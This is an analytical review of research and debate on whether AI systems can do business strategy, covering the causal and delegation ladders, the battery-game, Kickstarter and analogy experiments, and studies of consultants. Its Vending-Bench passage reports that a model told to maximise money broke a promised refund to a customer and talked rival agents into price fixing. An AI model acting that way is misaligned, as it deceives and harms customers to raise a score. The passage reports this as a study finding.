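Training reduces a model's average error over many examples, but may increase its error on the one case that a particular firm cares about. Felin adds, following the psychologist Gordon Allport, that statistics cannot measure anything unique to one person, because a scale requires a trait that varies across many people. Strategists often need to be unusual. Suppose the coffee firm's owner believes that a disused brewery would make a cheap canning plant. She profits only if she is right and other drinks companies doubt it, because if they all agreed with her, they would bid up the price until the brewery was no longer a bargain.

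Felin cites Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) for the point that patterns in a population explain little about a single case. But the book is better known for its evidence that statistical formulas usually predicted as well as, or better than, clinicians who judged patients individually. Meehl did allow that people should sometimes overrule a formula, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but they know he has just broken his leg.

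A firm's private circumstances may be like the broken leg. Unlike Meehl's formulas, an LLM can take such facts into account if someone supplies them. But Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, reports in her essay that irrelevant details can distract LLMs and that they are surprisingly poor at noticing missing information. The studies she cites for these findings date from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may do better. Failing to notice missing information would matter to the coffee firm, because its owner may never think to mention that two roasters would lose their jobs if the launch failed.

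Felin's case is stronger when successes are rare. Suppose a new kind of venture has a 3 per cent chance of returning fifty times the money invested and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns 1.5 times the investment, so it is worth backing. But there is a 40 per cent chance that thirty such ventures in the past all failed, and a system that learnt only from those thirty would avoid the next. Felin cites Bonelli (2025), who found that venture capitalists with data-driven tools moved towards start-ups that resembled past ones. However, a person who knew only about the same thirty ventures would make the same mistake. To do better, they would need a reason to think the next venture was different, and an AI system might be able to find one too.

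Felin also holds that disagreement is a sign of value. He cites research by Gius (2025), which he says found that disagreement among judges at venture competitions was among the best predictors of which start-ups succeeded. Suppose five judges all give one product 6 out of 10, and give another 10, 10, 3, 3 and 3. The second has a lower average, 5.8, but is more promising according to Gius's finding. Felin writes that AI is least equipped to recognise this kind of value. But the finding is a pattern across many start-ups, so a machine learning system could use it. The system would have more trouble deciding which of the five judges were right.

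James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, agrees with Felin that disagreement is valuable but wants AI to supply more of it. He reports that when LLMs were trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers, their written reasoning began to include back-and-forth argument, with more of it on harder problems. Commercial systems hide this argument and give the user one polished recommendation. In experiments by Evans and his colleagues, people who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. When they saw a debate between two AI systems, one on each side of their initial view, they judged more accurately. The experiments tested judgements of fact, so they don't show that such debates would help anyone choose a better strategy.

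Such arguments help only if the participants make different mistakes. If five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent when they all make the same errors. Csaszar expects virtual panels of experts to bring the wisdom of crowds to strategy without the frictions of human teams. But if the panel is five copies of one LLM playing different executives, their errors may be closer to identical than to independent.

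The same difficulty arises between firms. The strategy scholar Jay Barney and his colleagues argue that a tool every company can buy cannot give any of them a lasting advantage. Csaszar replies that the internet was also becoming widely available in 1995, yet Amazon and Google built lasting advantages because they understood its potential better than others. But he chose two winners from a very large number of early internet firms, so the comparison shows that such an advantage is possible, not that it is likely. In *What Leaders Need to Know About Strategy in the Age of AI*, an interview with his own business school, Michigan Ross, he says the advantage comes from things around the AI, such as a firm's own data and its network of users. None of this bears on whether AI can do strategy, because AI could give every drinks company an excellent strategy and competition might still leave none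 of them richer.

### Recombining what is already known

Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School grants that Felin's criticism of AI's causal reasoning is "technically correct". But he thinks that most strategy consists of recombining existing knowledge, which AI can do much faster than people. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, who built on thirty years of earlier research and failure in aviation.

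Felin and Holweg also used powered flight as an example in 2024, but for the opposite purpose. They stress that the inventors used a theory to choose their experiments, when most of the evidence at the time suggested that heavier-than-air flight would not work. Both descriptions fit the history. The Wrights used other people's designs, but when the published figures for lift proved wrong, they built a wind tunnel and measured it themselves. A system that could only recombine published figures would have inherited the errors, while one that could order wind-tunnel tests might have found them if it had some reason to doubt the figures.

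Felin objects that recombination alone doesn't explain how anyone finds the few useful combinations among the huge number of useless ones. Csaszar replies that programs for chess and Go judge positions only roughly, but find excellent moves because they examine so many. He expects AI systems to assess millions of pairings of business models and markets in the same way.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the assessment is. Suppose a system examines a million pairings, of which 100 are good. It recognises 90 per cent of the good ones and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the bad ones. Its shortlist contains 90 good ideas and 9,999 bad ones, so fewer than one in a hundred are good. That is still about ninety times better than picking at random. A chess program can correct its rough judgements by looking further ahead, sometimes all the way to checkmate, but a firm can't look ahead to see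 how an idea will turn out in the market. It has to try the ideas, and a nine-person firm can try only one.

Lakhani also replies that critics hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. Executives rarely work through a formal causal argument, he writes, and mostly rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. He would therefore compare AI with a real executive, not a perfect reasoner. As evidence that experts err, he cites a German study in which dentists had a false-positive rate of about 31 per cent and a false-negative rate of 49 per cent. (He says they were looking for cavities, but the study's title refers to disease around the roots of teeth.) His proposed comparison is fair, but the dental study can't provide it for strategy, because researchers can check whether a tooth is diseased, whereas firms rarely find out how a rejected strategy would have turned out.

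Hullman and Lakhani draw different conclusions from a study by Boussioux and colleagues (2024), which compared ideas from people with ideas produced with AI. Hullman cites it, among other studies, as evidence that the AI ideas were less novel and more incremental. Lakhani cites it as evidence that people working with AI produced more valuable and viable ideas than human crowds did, at a fraction of the cost. Both can be right, but a firm should care more about Hullman's finding if it needs an idea its rivals will miss, and more about Lakhani's if it needs a sound plan for an ordinary product.

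### A score to learn from

Csaszar argues that AI mainly lacks a way to learn whether a strategy was good, whereas a chess program receives the result of each game. He wants strategy scholars to make their field similarly verifiable with three kinds of test. AI systems could forecast results that later become known, such as how a share price reacts to an announcement. Experts could rate AI plans against human ones. A set of tests could measure the qualities a board looks for in a chief executive, including attitude to risk and the ability to reason about causes.

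Each of these scores can mislead. A share price movement reflects what investors think that day, and they may be wrong. Experts will favour plans they already find sensible, so their ratings are a poor test of an idea that is valuable because they have overlooked it. A system trained on such ratings would become more conventional, as Felin fears.

Forecasts of actual sales avoid this problem because customers determine the right answer. In the interview with Michigan Ross, Csaszar describes a study in which AI and people rank 30 projects that are still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and the researchers wait to see who was more accurate. Like a time-locked model, this design prevents hindsight. But people already came up with the 30 projects, so the study tests whether AI can pick a good idea from a list, not whether it can come up with a new one.

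In an earlier experiment, business plans by ChatGPT ranked slightly above human ones, but entrepreneurs had already chosen the problems that the plans addressed. According to the same interview, Csaszar and his co-authors kept the first paragraph of each human plan, which described the problem to be solved, and had ChatGPT write the rest.

### What AI can work out, and what firms will hand over

In their opening essay, Csaszar and colleagues try to separate the question of what kinds of reasoning strategy requires from the question of when firms will let AI decide. One co-author, Todd Zenger, has written with Felin about strategy as theory, so the essay presents both sides. It answers the first question with a "causal ladder". The computer scientist Judea Pearl had distinguished three levels of reasoning, based on associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise).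 The essay adapts these to strategy and adds a fourth.

| Level | Question | Example from the coffee firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if things continue as they are? | Forecasting next summer's orders from cafés |
| 2 | What happens if we take a familiar action? | Estimating how a 10 per cent price cut would change orders |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something we have never done? | Judging from the experience of small brewers whether cans would sell |
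| 4 | What new arrangement would make a desired future possible? | Designing a canning line that the cafés own jointly |

The essay illustrates the step from the first level to the second with DoorDash, a food-delivery company. Suppose the company sends coupons to 1,000 of its keenest customers and 300 of them order, compared with 100 of 1,000 customers without coupons. The difference would suggest that the coupons produced 200 orders, but if 250 of the keen customers would have ordered anyway, the coupons produced only 50. A system that relies only on the association between coupons and orders would send out far too many coupons.

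The two upper levels are harder to tell apart. The essay's example of the third level is Apple, which designed its own chips for phones and then inferred that the same approach would work for laptops. Its examples of the fourth include Apple's Macintosh, which Steve Jobs designed to be elegant and easy to use. But the Macintosh took much of its graphical interface from earlier work at Xerox, so it could equally count as an extension of someone else's idea. If people reach the fourth level largely by recombining third-level ideas, Lakhani's case is stronger.

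The essay's division of labour, in which people frame the problem and make the commitment, doesn't follow from this ladder. Whether people must frame the problem depends on what AI can do, which may change, while who makes the commitment depends on what firms will allow.

A second ladder deals with that. On its lowest tier, AI works like an analyst who gathers and summarises information. On the next it recommends options, as a junior associate would. On the third it makes recurring decisions within fixed limits, like the manager of a unit, and on the fourth it makes major commitments, like a chief executive. Csaszar and colleagues expect firms to move up as four conditions are met:

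- someone can score the decisions credibly and repeatedly;
- the firm can limit or reverse the damage from a mistake;
- the firm can state what a good result is without inviting the system to exploit the wording;
- someone can audit the system and answer for what it does.

The coffee firm could let an agent change the online price of its beans by up to 5 per cent each day. The sales figures would arrive within days, a bad price would lose little money, and the owner could check the agent's log. Selling the can in supermarkets meets almost none of the conditions. The owner will make that choice once, and she can't easily win back the cafés if it goes wrong.

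The essay concludes from this that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Its precedent is algorithmic trading, where firms quickly handed decisions to machines once they could clearly measure that the machines did better. The essay leaves open whether AI will come to reason about causes as people do or will get good results by other means, such as prediction and search. In speech recognition, engineers took the second route, because they often made more progress with systems that learned from data than by writing in the rules of linguistics.

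This forecast is plausible, but the essay supports it with analogies and gives no data on what firms have delegated. A busy or careless owner might hand over a decision when none of the four conditions is met. Measurement may also change which strategies firms choose. If agents run only the parts of a business where results can be scored quickly, those parts will improve fastest and may attract more of the money. A drinks company could drift towards weekly promotions and away from products whose success takes five years to judge, without anyone deciding that it should.

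Because of the third condition, the ladder does not extend to final goals, which no score can test. No amount of progress up the ladder is therefore evidence about whether AI should choose a firm's purpose.

### Goals that change during the work

The delegation ladder assumes that a firm can state its goal first and delegate the work afterwards. Hullman doubts that strategy happens in this order. In her account, a firm gathers information, asks new questions and revises its goals and commitments as it goes. The coffee firm's owner, for example, realised how much she minded dismissing her roasters only after asking whether the can would make money. An agent that took her first question as final and went ahead would have served a goal she no longer held.

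Hullman concludes that people must stay involved throughout, to check that the strategy still represents what they want. If they don't understand the assumptions made at each step, she writes, there is no reason to expect the result to match their goals. That is a little too strong, since an agent that had learnt their preferences from their earlier choices might match their goals fairly well. But it can't learn preferences they haven't formed yet. Her argument implies that people are needed as the source of the goals, even if AI is better at every other part of the work. They needn't do much of the analysis, and Hullman notes that LLMs can help strategists articulate their goals.

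Mari Sako, a management scholar at the University of Oxford, compares strategists with doctors and lawyers, who diagnose a problem, reason about it and treat it. In a merger, this would mean collecting the financial facts, applying financial knowledge to them and recommending how to structure the deal. She thinks that AI may largely take over diagnosis and much of the reasoning, but that treatment will be hardest to automate because it depends on context and on know-how that experts can't fully write down.

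None of the three can start until someone has framed the problem. Sako points out that exams give candidates their problems, so high marks on medical exams are weak evidence of this ability. An agent that tells the coffee firm's owner exactly how to launch a canned drink may never check whether her cafés are about to close. Sako accepts that AI could suggest problems as well as solutions, but says that people would still need to choose among them, and that different firms would choose differently. Different firms may well need to work on different problems, but an AI system that knew each firm in detail could also choose differently for each, so this last point is weaker than the rest.

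Sako's essay draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. In an easy task, the link between action and result is simple and observable. In a hard one, what works depends so much on circumstances that nobody knows a general answer. Sako accepts that technology may one day make hard tasks easy, but says scholars should still ask then whether full automation is desirable. She doubts that anyone will find it morally repugnant to let AI do most strategy work, as they might with jobs that center on human contact. If she is right, the claim that people must keep authority over strategy will need better support than a general dislike of putting machines in charge.

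Aaron Chatterji, a strategy scholar at Duke University, argues that laws and norms will keep humans involved in many decisions that AI could make, because people want empathy and accountability from another person. He was also OpenAI's chief economist when his essay appeared, although he wrote it as a professor. He is predicting what organisations will allow, and they might allow it for bad reasons as well as good ones.

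### Whether Csaszar exempts goal setting

Csaszar is the debate's clearest advocate of AI strategy, but he reportedly thinks that AI cannot take over the choice of goals. In *Should GenAI Do Strategy?*, Michael Olenick, who founded the strategy software company VSTRAT.ai, says, paraphrasing Csaszar, that two things cannot be outsourced: setting goals at the beginning, "which is what we care about and why", and answering for the outcome at the end.

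Csaszar's published statements support the claim that people must keep deciding strategy much better than they support any claim about whether AI can set goals. Olenick (2026), in *At Michigan Ross, Training Students To Leverage Increased Cognition*, asked him where people fit in. Csaszar compared AI to a consulting firm, which generates alternatives while the client guides it, provides context and decides. He said that people would still have to formulate and select a strategy, put it into practice and take the risk, and that someone had to be accountable. He limited this to "the foreseeable future" and did not mention goal setting. In his interview with Michigan Ross, he similarly said that the manager must decide because the manager is responsible.

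IADS's *AI is revolutionising strategic decision-making* (2026), a department-store association's summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article, contains something closer to the first half. According to the summary, the article leaves judgement about beliefs, risk tolerance and identity to people. The article's subject and date match one that Csaszar wrote for the magazine, but the summary doesn't name the author. A firm's identity is close to its mission, so Olenick's paraphrase may well be fair, but it is weaker evidence than a statement by Csaszar himself.

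Olenick would keep people at both ends of the work because an executive can go bankrupt or to prison and an AI system cannot. That supports human accountability, but it would apply equally to a system that chose goals better than any executive. Olenick's view also fits poorly with Hullman's account, in which people keep revising their goals in the middle of the work, the part Olenick expects machines to do more and more of.

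Olenick is firmer in a later article, *AI Will Help Formulate Strategy, But Should Never Finish It*. He recommends using AI throughout the strategy process but not to make the decision, a rule that suits a company selling software for the process. One of his reasons is that only a strategist knows the firm's people, suppliers and customers, but a firm could partly fix this by giving the system better records. He also says that the rule follows from the definition of strategy. By that definition, AI could never do strategy, even if the coffee firm's agent consistently made better choices than its owner.

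## Tests of AI systems as strategists

Researchers can avoid arguments about definitions by letting AI systems make strategic decisions alone and comparing the results with people's. Every such test needs a goal and a score, and the researchers usually choose both, so a high score is little evidence that AI can choose a goal. But in the most detailed of these tests, nobody told the players how they would be scored, so they had to decide what to aim for.

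### Business plans and a simulated car maker

The ChatGPT business plans described earlier come from a 2024 study by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim. Allen and McDonald report in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) that the study's evaluators rated the AI plans 0.14 standard deviations above the human ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI plan would be rated above a randomly chosen human plan about 54 per cent of the time. The study also had GPT-3.5 rate start-ups' strategies. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.52 with those of expert judges, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

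Doshi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to generate 60 business models and had groups of LLMs compare them two at a time. They repeated this with 60 real plans from a start-up competition at an American university. According to Allen and McDonald's summary, the LLMs' judgements were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings resembled those of human experts. Both studies used expert opinion as the standard, so close agreement could mean that the LLMs and the experts were making the same mistakes.

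A University of Cambridge simulation scored players on business results instead. Hamza Mudassir and his colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2024 that they had GPT-4o and 344 students and bank executives each run a simulated car maker. They asked each player to maximise the company's market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible. GPT-4o beat the best people on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner. The model had fitted the company closely to normal conditions and coped badly with shocks such as the fall in demand during the covid pandemic.

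### Eight years at a battery company

Allen and McDonald tested 34 LLMs, 21 proprietary and 13 open-source, on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a fictional manufacturer for up to eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue, and supercapacitors, a newer technology, bring in the rest. Each year the player submits 14 numbers, seven for each technology: a sales forecast, a price, and research budgets for five aspects of the technology, such as recharge time.

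The research budget is at most 3 per cent of forecast revenue, which is never enough to fund everything. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old batteries, and no decision can fully prevent this. Supercapacitors need several years of concentrated research before customers want them, but sales can then grow very fast. A player who ignores them can still make large profits by cutting the cost of the old batteries, although the company usually ends up weaker than it started. Moving to supercapacitors too early uses up the profits that fund the research. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest early investments in the new one.

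The main test used the game's "advanced" mode, in which the player can also lose the job. This happens if sales fall 50 per cent short of the forecast in any year, if they stay more than 20 per cent short for over three years, or if the company loses money three years running.

A program gave each model the information that a student would see and entered its answers into the game. Because a model might have read how to win, the program also renamed the company EnergyCo and called supercapacitors Quantum Storage Cells. Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, and four gave descriptions that matched published teaching materials, but none gave useful advice when asked about EnergyCo. That check was fairly weak, because a model given the full data could still recognise the game from its structure. But recognition would have raised the scores, so it can't easily explain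 why some of the strongest models did badly.

The human results came from 249 MBA students at a leading American university, who played between 2018 and 2025. Allen and McDonald used only their first attempts, which took one to two hours. The average student made a total profit of $62 million on revenue of $1.3 billion. Their course covered how new technologies displace old ones, so they probably expected supercapacitors to matter. Allen and McDonald therefore treat the students as a reference point, not a controlled comparison.

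### How the composite score works

The score is the average of three outcomes: total profit, revenue from supercapacitors in the final year, and total revenue excluding that amount. Allen and McDonald first rescaled each outcome so that the worst run in the data got 0 and the best got 1.

A run's score therefore depends on which other runs it is compared with. Suppose final-year supercapacitor revenue ranges from zero to $400 million across those runs. A run that reaches $100 million gets 0.25 on that part of the score. If one more run reached $1 billion, the same $100 million would get only 0.10.

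The ranking also depends on how the measures are weighted. If one player scores 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on total revenue and 0.1 on supercapacitor revenue, and another scores 0.6 on all three, the second wins by 0.60 to 0.43 with equal weights. If profit counted for 70 per cent and the other two for 15 per cent each, the first would win by 0.69 to 0.60. The two revenue measures together make up two-thirds of the score, and they had a correlation of 0.76 in the LLMs' runs, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the other. A company's board might well want growth to count for that much, but Allen and McDonald's choice of weights is a value premise in Simon's sense.

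### Older models beat newer ones

GPT-3.5 and other early models did far worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. But OpenAI's larger o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below that average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, both released in late 2025. Most of the open-source models did much worse than the proprietary ones.

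The newer models made high profits but earned little revenue from supercapacitors. GPT-5, for example, stopped all research on the new technology "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Some of these models also lost the job early, which reduced their total supercapacitor revenue, but that revenue was low relative to their profits even in the years they kept the job.

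In their main text, Allen and McDonald credit the leading models with skilful timing of investments and prices. But in an endnote they report that o3-mini often did well because it set cautious prices that made dismissal less likely. In many runs it finished with about $50 million in revenue from supercapacitors after investing very little in them. Avoiding dismissal is a managerial skill, but a different one from knowing when to invest in a new technology.

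The game also has a "basic" mode, in which nobody can lose the job. In this mode, o3-mini did noticeably worse, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came first. Most of the other recent models still made high profits and neglected supercapacitors. Allen and McDonald suggest that companies may have tuned recent models for coding, chat and science in ways that made them worse at handling uncertainty. GPT-5.2's result is evidence against a general decline in newer models, since it was one of the newest they tested.

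The test's public page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes consistent improvement followed by a recent regression. The newest models in the published paper date from late 2025, so its ranking is poor evidence about newer models.

### Which goal the models chose

The standard prompt asked each model to make the coming year's decisions from the information provided, but gave no goal. Nobody told the students whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth either. The game's designers left this open on purpose, because real managers have to weigh such aims against one another. The composite score therefore measures both which aims a player put first and how well the player pursued them.

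GPT-5 may have understood the game and decided that profit mattered most, in which case it did what it set out to do. Suppose $10 million of research would bring in $4 million by the end of year eight and $50 million afterwards. A manager who cares only about profit within the eight years should not spend the money, while one who cares about the company's future should. The standard prompt did not specify which kind of manager GPT-5 should be.

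This makes the battery game rare evidence of how AI systems prioritise when nobody has ranked the aims for them. Several of the strongest models of 2025 put near-term profit first. A low composite score can't show that this was wrong, because the score depends on an assumption about how much each aim should count. But it does suggest that a firm that hands its strategy to an AI system without stating its priorities may get priorities it wouldn't have chosen.

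Allen and McDonald also checked whether the newer models had taken profit to be the objective. They reran the game and told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology by the end of year 10 while keeping the existing markets profitable. A run lasts at most eight years, so the deadline may have confused some of the models. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, and still did worse than the best older models had done under the original prompt. Their choice of goal therefore seems to explain only part of their poor scores.

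The new prompt also made the earlier leaders do worse. Models such as o3-mini spent too much on the new technology, gave up the profits that paid for it and lost the job much sooner. The average score fell, but newer models now tended to beat older ones. The paper's most surprising result, that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, therefore appeared only when the models had to choose the goal themselves.

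Neither prompt shows how well the models play when they know how they will be scored. A better test would give some models the formula for the composite score and ask others to state their goals before the first year. If GPT-5 named profit and earned a great deal of it, its low composite score would reflect its priorities. If it named long-term growth but still stopped the research, its strategy would be bad by its own standard.

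### Forecasting which products will sell

The Kickstarter study that Csaszar described to Michigan Ross did give its forecasters an explicit goal. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked LLMs and people to predict which technology projects would raise the most money. All 30 projects were American and launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 summarized each project in about 500 words, without names, pictures or the amount raised so far. The researchers published the forecasts before they knew the results.

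Each of 19 LLMs compared all 30 projects in pairs, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The researchers also recruited 346 people with managerial experience, who each judged three pairs, and combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without using AI.

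| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best LLM | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Guessing would put half the pairs in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the managers, but its lead over the best investor could be chance, since a gap that large would arise about 6 per cent of the time if the two were equally good (p = 0.063). The comparison is also between the best of 19 models and the best of three people, and the larger group is more likely to contain a lucky forecaster. The gap looks wider in the paper's discussion, which gives the best investor's accuracy as roughly 60 per cent instead of the 67 per cent in the results.

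Venture investors care more about finding the few big successes than about ranking every project correctly. Csaszar and colleagues therefore compared the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects with the total for the five that raised the most. The best investor's picks raised 50 per cent of that total, and those of several LLMs raised more than 83 per cent. But the top five in the managers' combined ranking raised 85 per cent, which Csaszar and colleagues overlook in their discussion when they give 50 per cent as the best human result.

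Two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78 per cent of the money that went to the true top five, so this measure mostly depends on whether a forecaster picked those two.

The projects were also easier to tell apart than the phrase "strategic foresight" suggests. Thirteen were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Based on the amounts in the paper's appendix, always choosing the physical product, and tossing a coin when both projects were of the same kind, would put about 69 per cent of pairs in the right order, slightly better than the best investor. The comparison isn't fair, because anyone can find such a rule after seeing the results. But an LLM trained on text about earlier crowdfunding campaigns might have learned that gadgets tend to raise more than apps, and could have done well without any theory of why a particular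 product would succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79 per cent of pairs in the right order, which suggests that it used more than this one pattern.

Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that Felin's view could be right despite their results, because consumers quickly decide whether a Kickstarter campaign succeeds and the forecasters had standardised information. A company entering a new industry would have neither advantage. The researchers also repeated the test with 26 other projects, using only LLMs. The models were slightly less accurate, and their ranking changed a good deal, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two sets of results.

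Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were among the best forecasters in the Kickstarter test, although both did worse than the students in the battery game. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tended to forecast better. In the battery game, however, the latest models did worse than earlier ones with lower scores on a hard science exam. The clearer goal in the forecasting task may explain some of this difference, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A forecaster makes a single choice between two summaries, while a manager makes decisions over eight years and must deal with the results of earlier ones.

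In a related study, Qu, Kumar and Tong used machine learning to predict how the stock market would react to the announcement of an acquisition, one of the most expensive strategic decisions a company makes. The predictions improved the choice of deals and targets, according to Technology and Innovation Management's *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), a summary of the journal issue. Larger gaps between the predicted and actual reactions were associated with more learning, which the researchers inferred from how long deals took to complete. The study judged deals by investors' reactions, and a company's directors may have aims that investors don't share.

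### Finding the right comparison

Strategists who lack data often reason by analogy, and a bad analogy can lead to expensive mistakes. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) gives the example of a drone maker that plans to charge customers for each hour of flight. Rolls-Royce, which keeps ownership of some jet engines and charges airlines by the hour, is a better comparison than the more obvious one with razors, where the seller earns its money from the blades. The drone maker would also charge for the use of its machine, and it would pay for maintenance and parts itself.

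The experiment gave 199 business students in France and eight LLMs two short stories and then a business problem. One story, about treating a tumour with radiation, illustrated splitting up a force and making the parts converge. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. Each story fitted one of two problems, one about a factory and the other about a personnel department. Some participants received a hint that one of the stories might help. Each LLM answered each problem 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, which produced 512 answers in total.

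Sen and colleagues measured what share of the correct matches each group found (recall) and what share of its proposed matches were correct (precision). Suppose ten of twenty possible analogies fit a problem. A person who proposes four, of which three fit, has a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 30 per cent. An LLM that proposes eighteen, including all ten that fit, has a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of 56 per cent.

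With a hint, the students' precision was 70 to 75 per cent and their recall 20 to 40 per cent. The LLMs found almost every true match, but they also accepted false ones and built coherent arguments on them. With a hint, the models trained to reason step by step came close to the students' precision. The Csaszar and colleagues paper on Kickstarter cites this experiment as showing that LLMs match analogies better than people do, but Sen and colleagues conclude the opposite.

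Sen and colleagues recommend that LLMs propose analogies and people choose among them. This advice is open to doubt, because someone who rejects a false analogy may still not know what to do. The students often had no answer at all. Even with a hint, 4 of 46 solved the factory problem and 17 of 46 the personnel problem, while the reasoning models solved 60 to 80 per cent. Newer models may also be more selective about analogies than the eight tested, which included GPT-4 and several small systems.

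The researchers decided in advance which story belonged to which problem, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer used the right causal idea. An LLM may give another LLM's wording more credit than a student's. Real strategists also have no right answer set in advance. For example, whether canned coffee is more like craft beer or bottled water depends partly on what kind of company the coffee firm's owner wants.

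### Running a vending machine

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives an AI agent a goal and leaves it to run a simulated business over hundreds of decisions. In the original version, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee, and its score is its net worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for the only person who played. But even its results varied widely, and in its worst run it ended with slightly less than it started with. Agents sometimes misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered.

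Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported an average of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro a few months earlier. Gemini 3 had scored below the MBA students in the battery game, but the Vending-Bench 2 prompt specified exactly what to maximise.

Andon Labs told agents to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and Opus 4.6 went further than most shop owners would want. Andon Labs found that the model promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. In a version with several competing machines, it also persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Both tactics could raise the score, because Andon Labs counted only money. Withholding the refund saved money in the simulation, but customers of real shops run by agents can complain.

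## Studies of people who make strategic decisions with AI

Firms rarely leave strategy to an AI agent alone. More often, a person asks an AI system for help and then decides. In the debate he published with colleagues, Csaszar writes that the near-term question is whether people with AI can do better strategy than people without it. He predicts they will, at least where someone can verify the outcome.

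That comparison can't show whether the person is still needed. Suppose the coffee firm's owner picks the better of two products 60 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent of the time with an LLM. The LLM has helped her, but if it would have been right 75 per cent of the time without her, she has made its answers worse. The best-known experiments on joint decisions didn't test AI working alone, so they are better evidence of how AI helps people than of whether people improve AI's decisions.

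### Gains and losses at Boston Consulting Group

In an early and much-cited experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic work to do with or without GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks, about developing a new shoe, suited GPT-4 well. Consultants who used it completed 12 per cent more of the tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders scored over 40 per cent higher. Those who had started below average gained the most.

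In another task, consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, because the spreadsheet was misleading to anyone who missed a clue in the interview notes. About 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who used it.

The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would fail, so the result is evidence of what happens when AI is wrong, but not of how often it is wrong. Most consultants could solve the problem unaided, and using AI caused some of them to fail. Today's models might well solve that case. But the researchers called the frontier "jagged" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it, and people who switch to a better model still have to find out where its limits are.

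### A wider view of two start-ups

Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, studied how using an LLM changes the way a person understands a decision. Their 348 participants, recruited online, had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. Each watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter campaigns from 2023, listed the pros and cons of each, and chose the one they thought more likely to succeed. The successful campaign sold a water-filter bottle, and the failed one sold a charging and storage product for power sockets. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and gave some only three minutes to evaluate each start-up.

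| Measure | No time limit, no LLM | No time limit, LLM | Time limit, no LLM | Time limit, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered, out of 20 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Chose the successful start-up | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |
| Sense of owning the pros and cons | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Information overload | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The categories were ten kinds of consideration, such as costs and market size, counted separately for each start-up. People with the LLM covered more categories, but in less detail. They also gave more attention to matters beyond the customer, such as costs, funding and ease of imitation. With no time limit, the share of their points about such matters rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

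The experiment's design produced some of this breadth. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons based on the same strategic criteria they later used to measure breadth, so a participant who copied its answer would score well. A printed checklist of these criteria might have had a similar effect.

None of the differences in how often people chose the successful start-up was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the LLM didn't help. Across both time conditions, 65 per cent of people with the LLM chose correctly, compared with 58 per cent of those without it. With samples of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 3 percentage points worse to 18 points better. The experiment also used only one pair of start-ups, so anyone who preferred outdoor gear to household gadgets got the answer right. To prevent the chatbot from inventing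 facts, the researchers told it to use only information from the videos. It therefore couldn't draw on what it had learned about similar products, which is one of the main reasons to consult an LLM.

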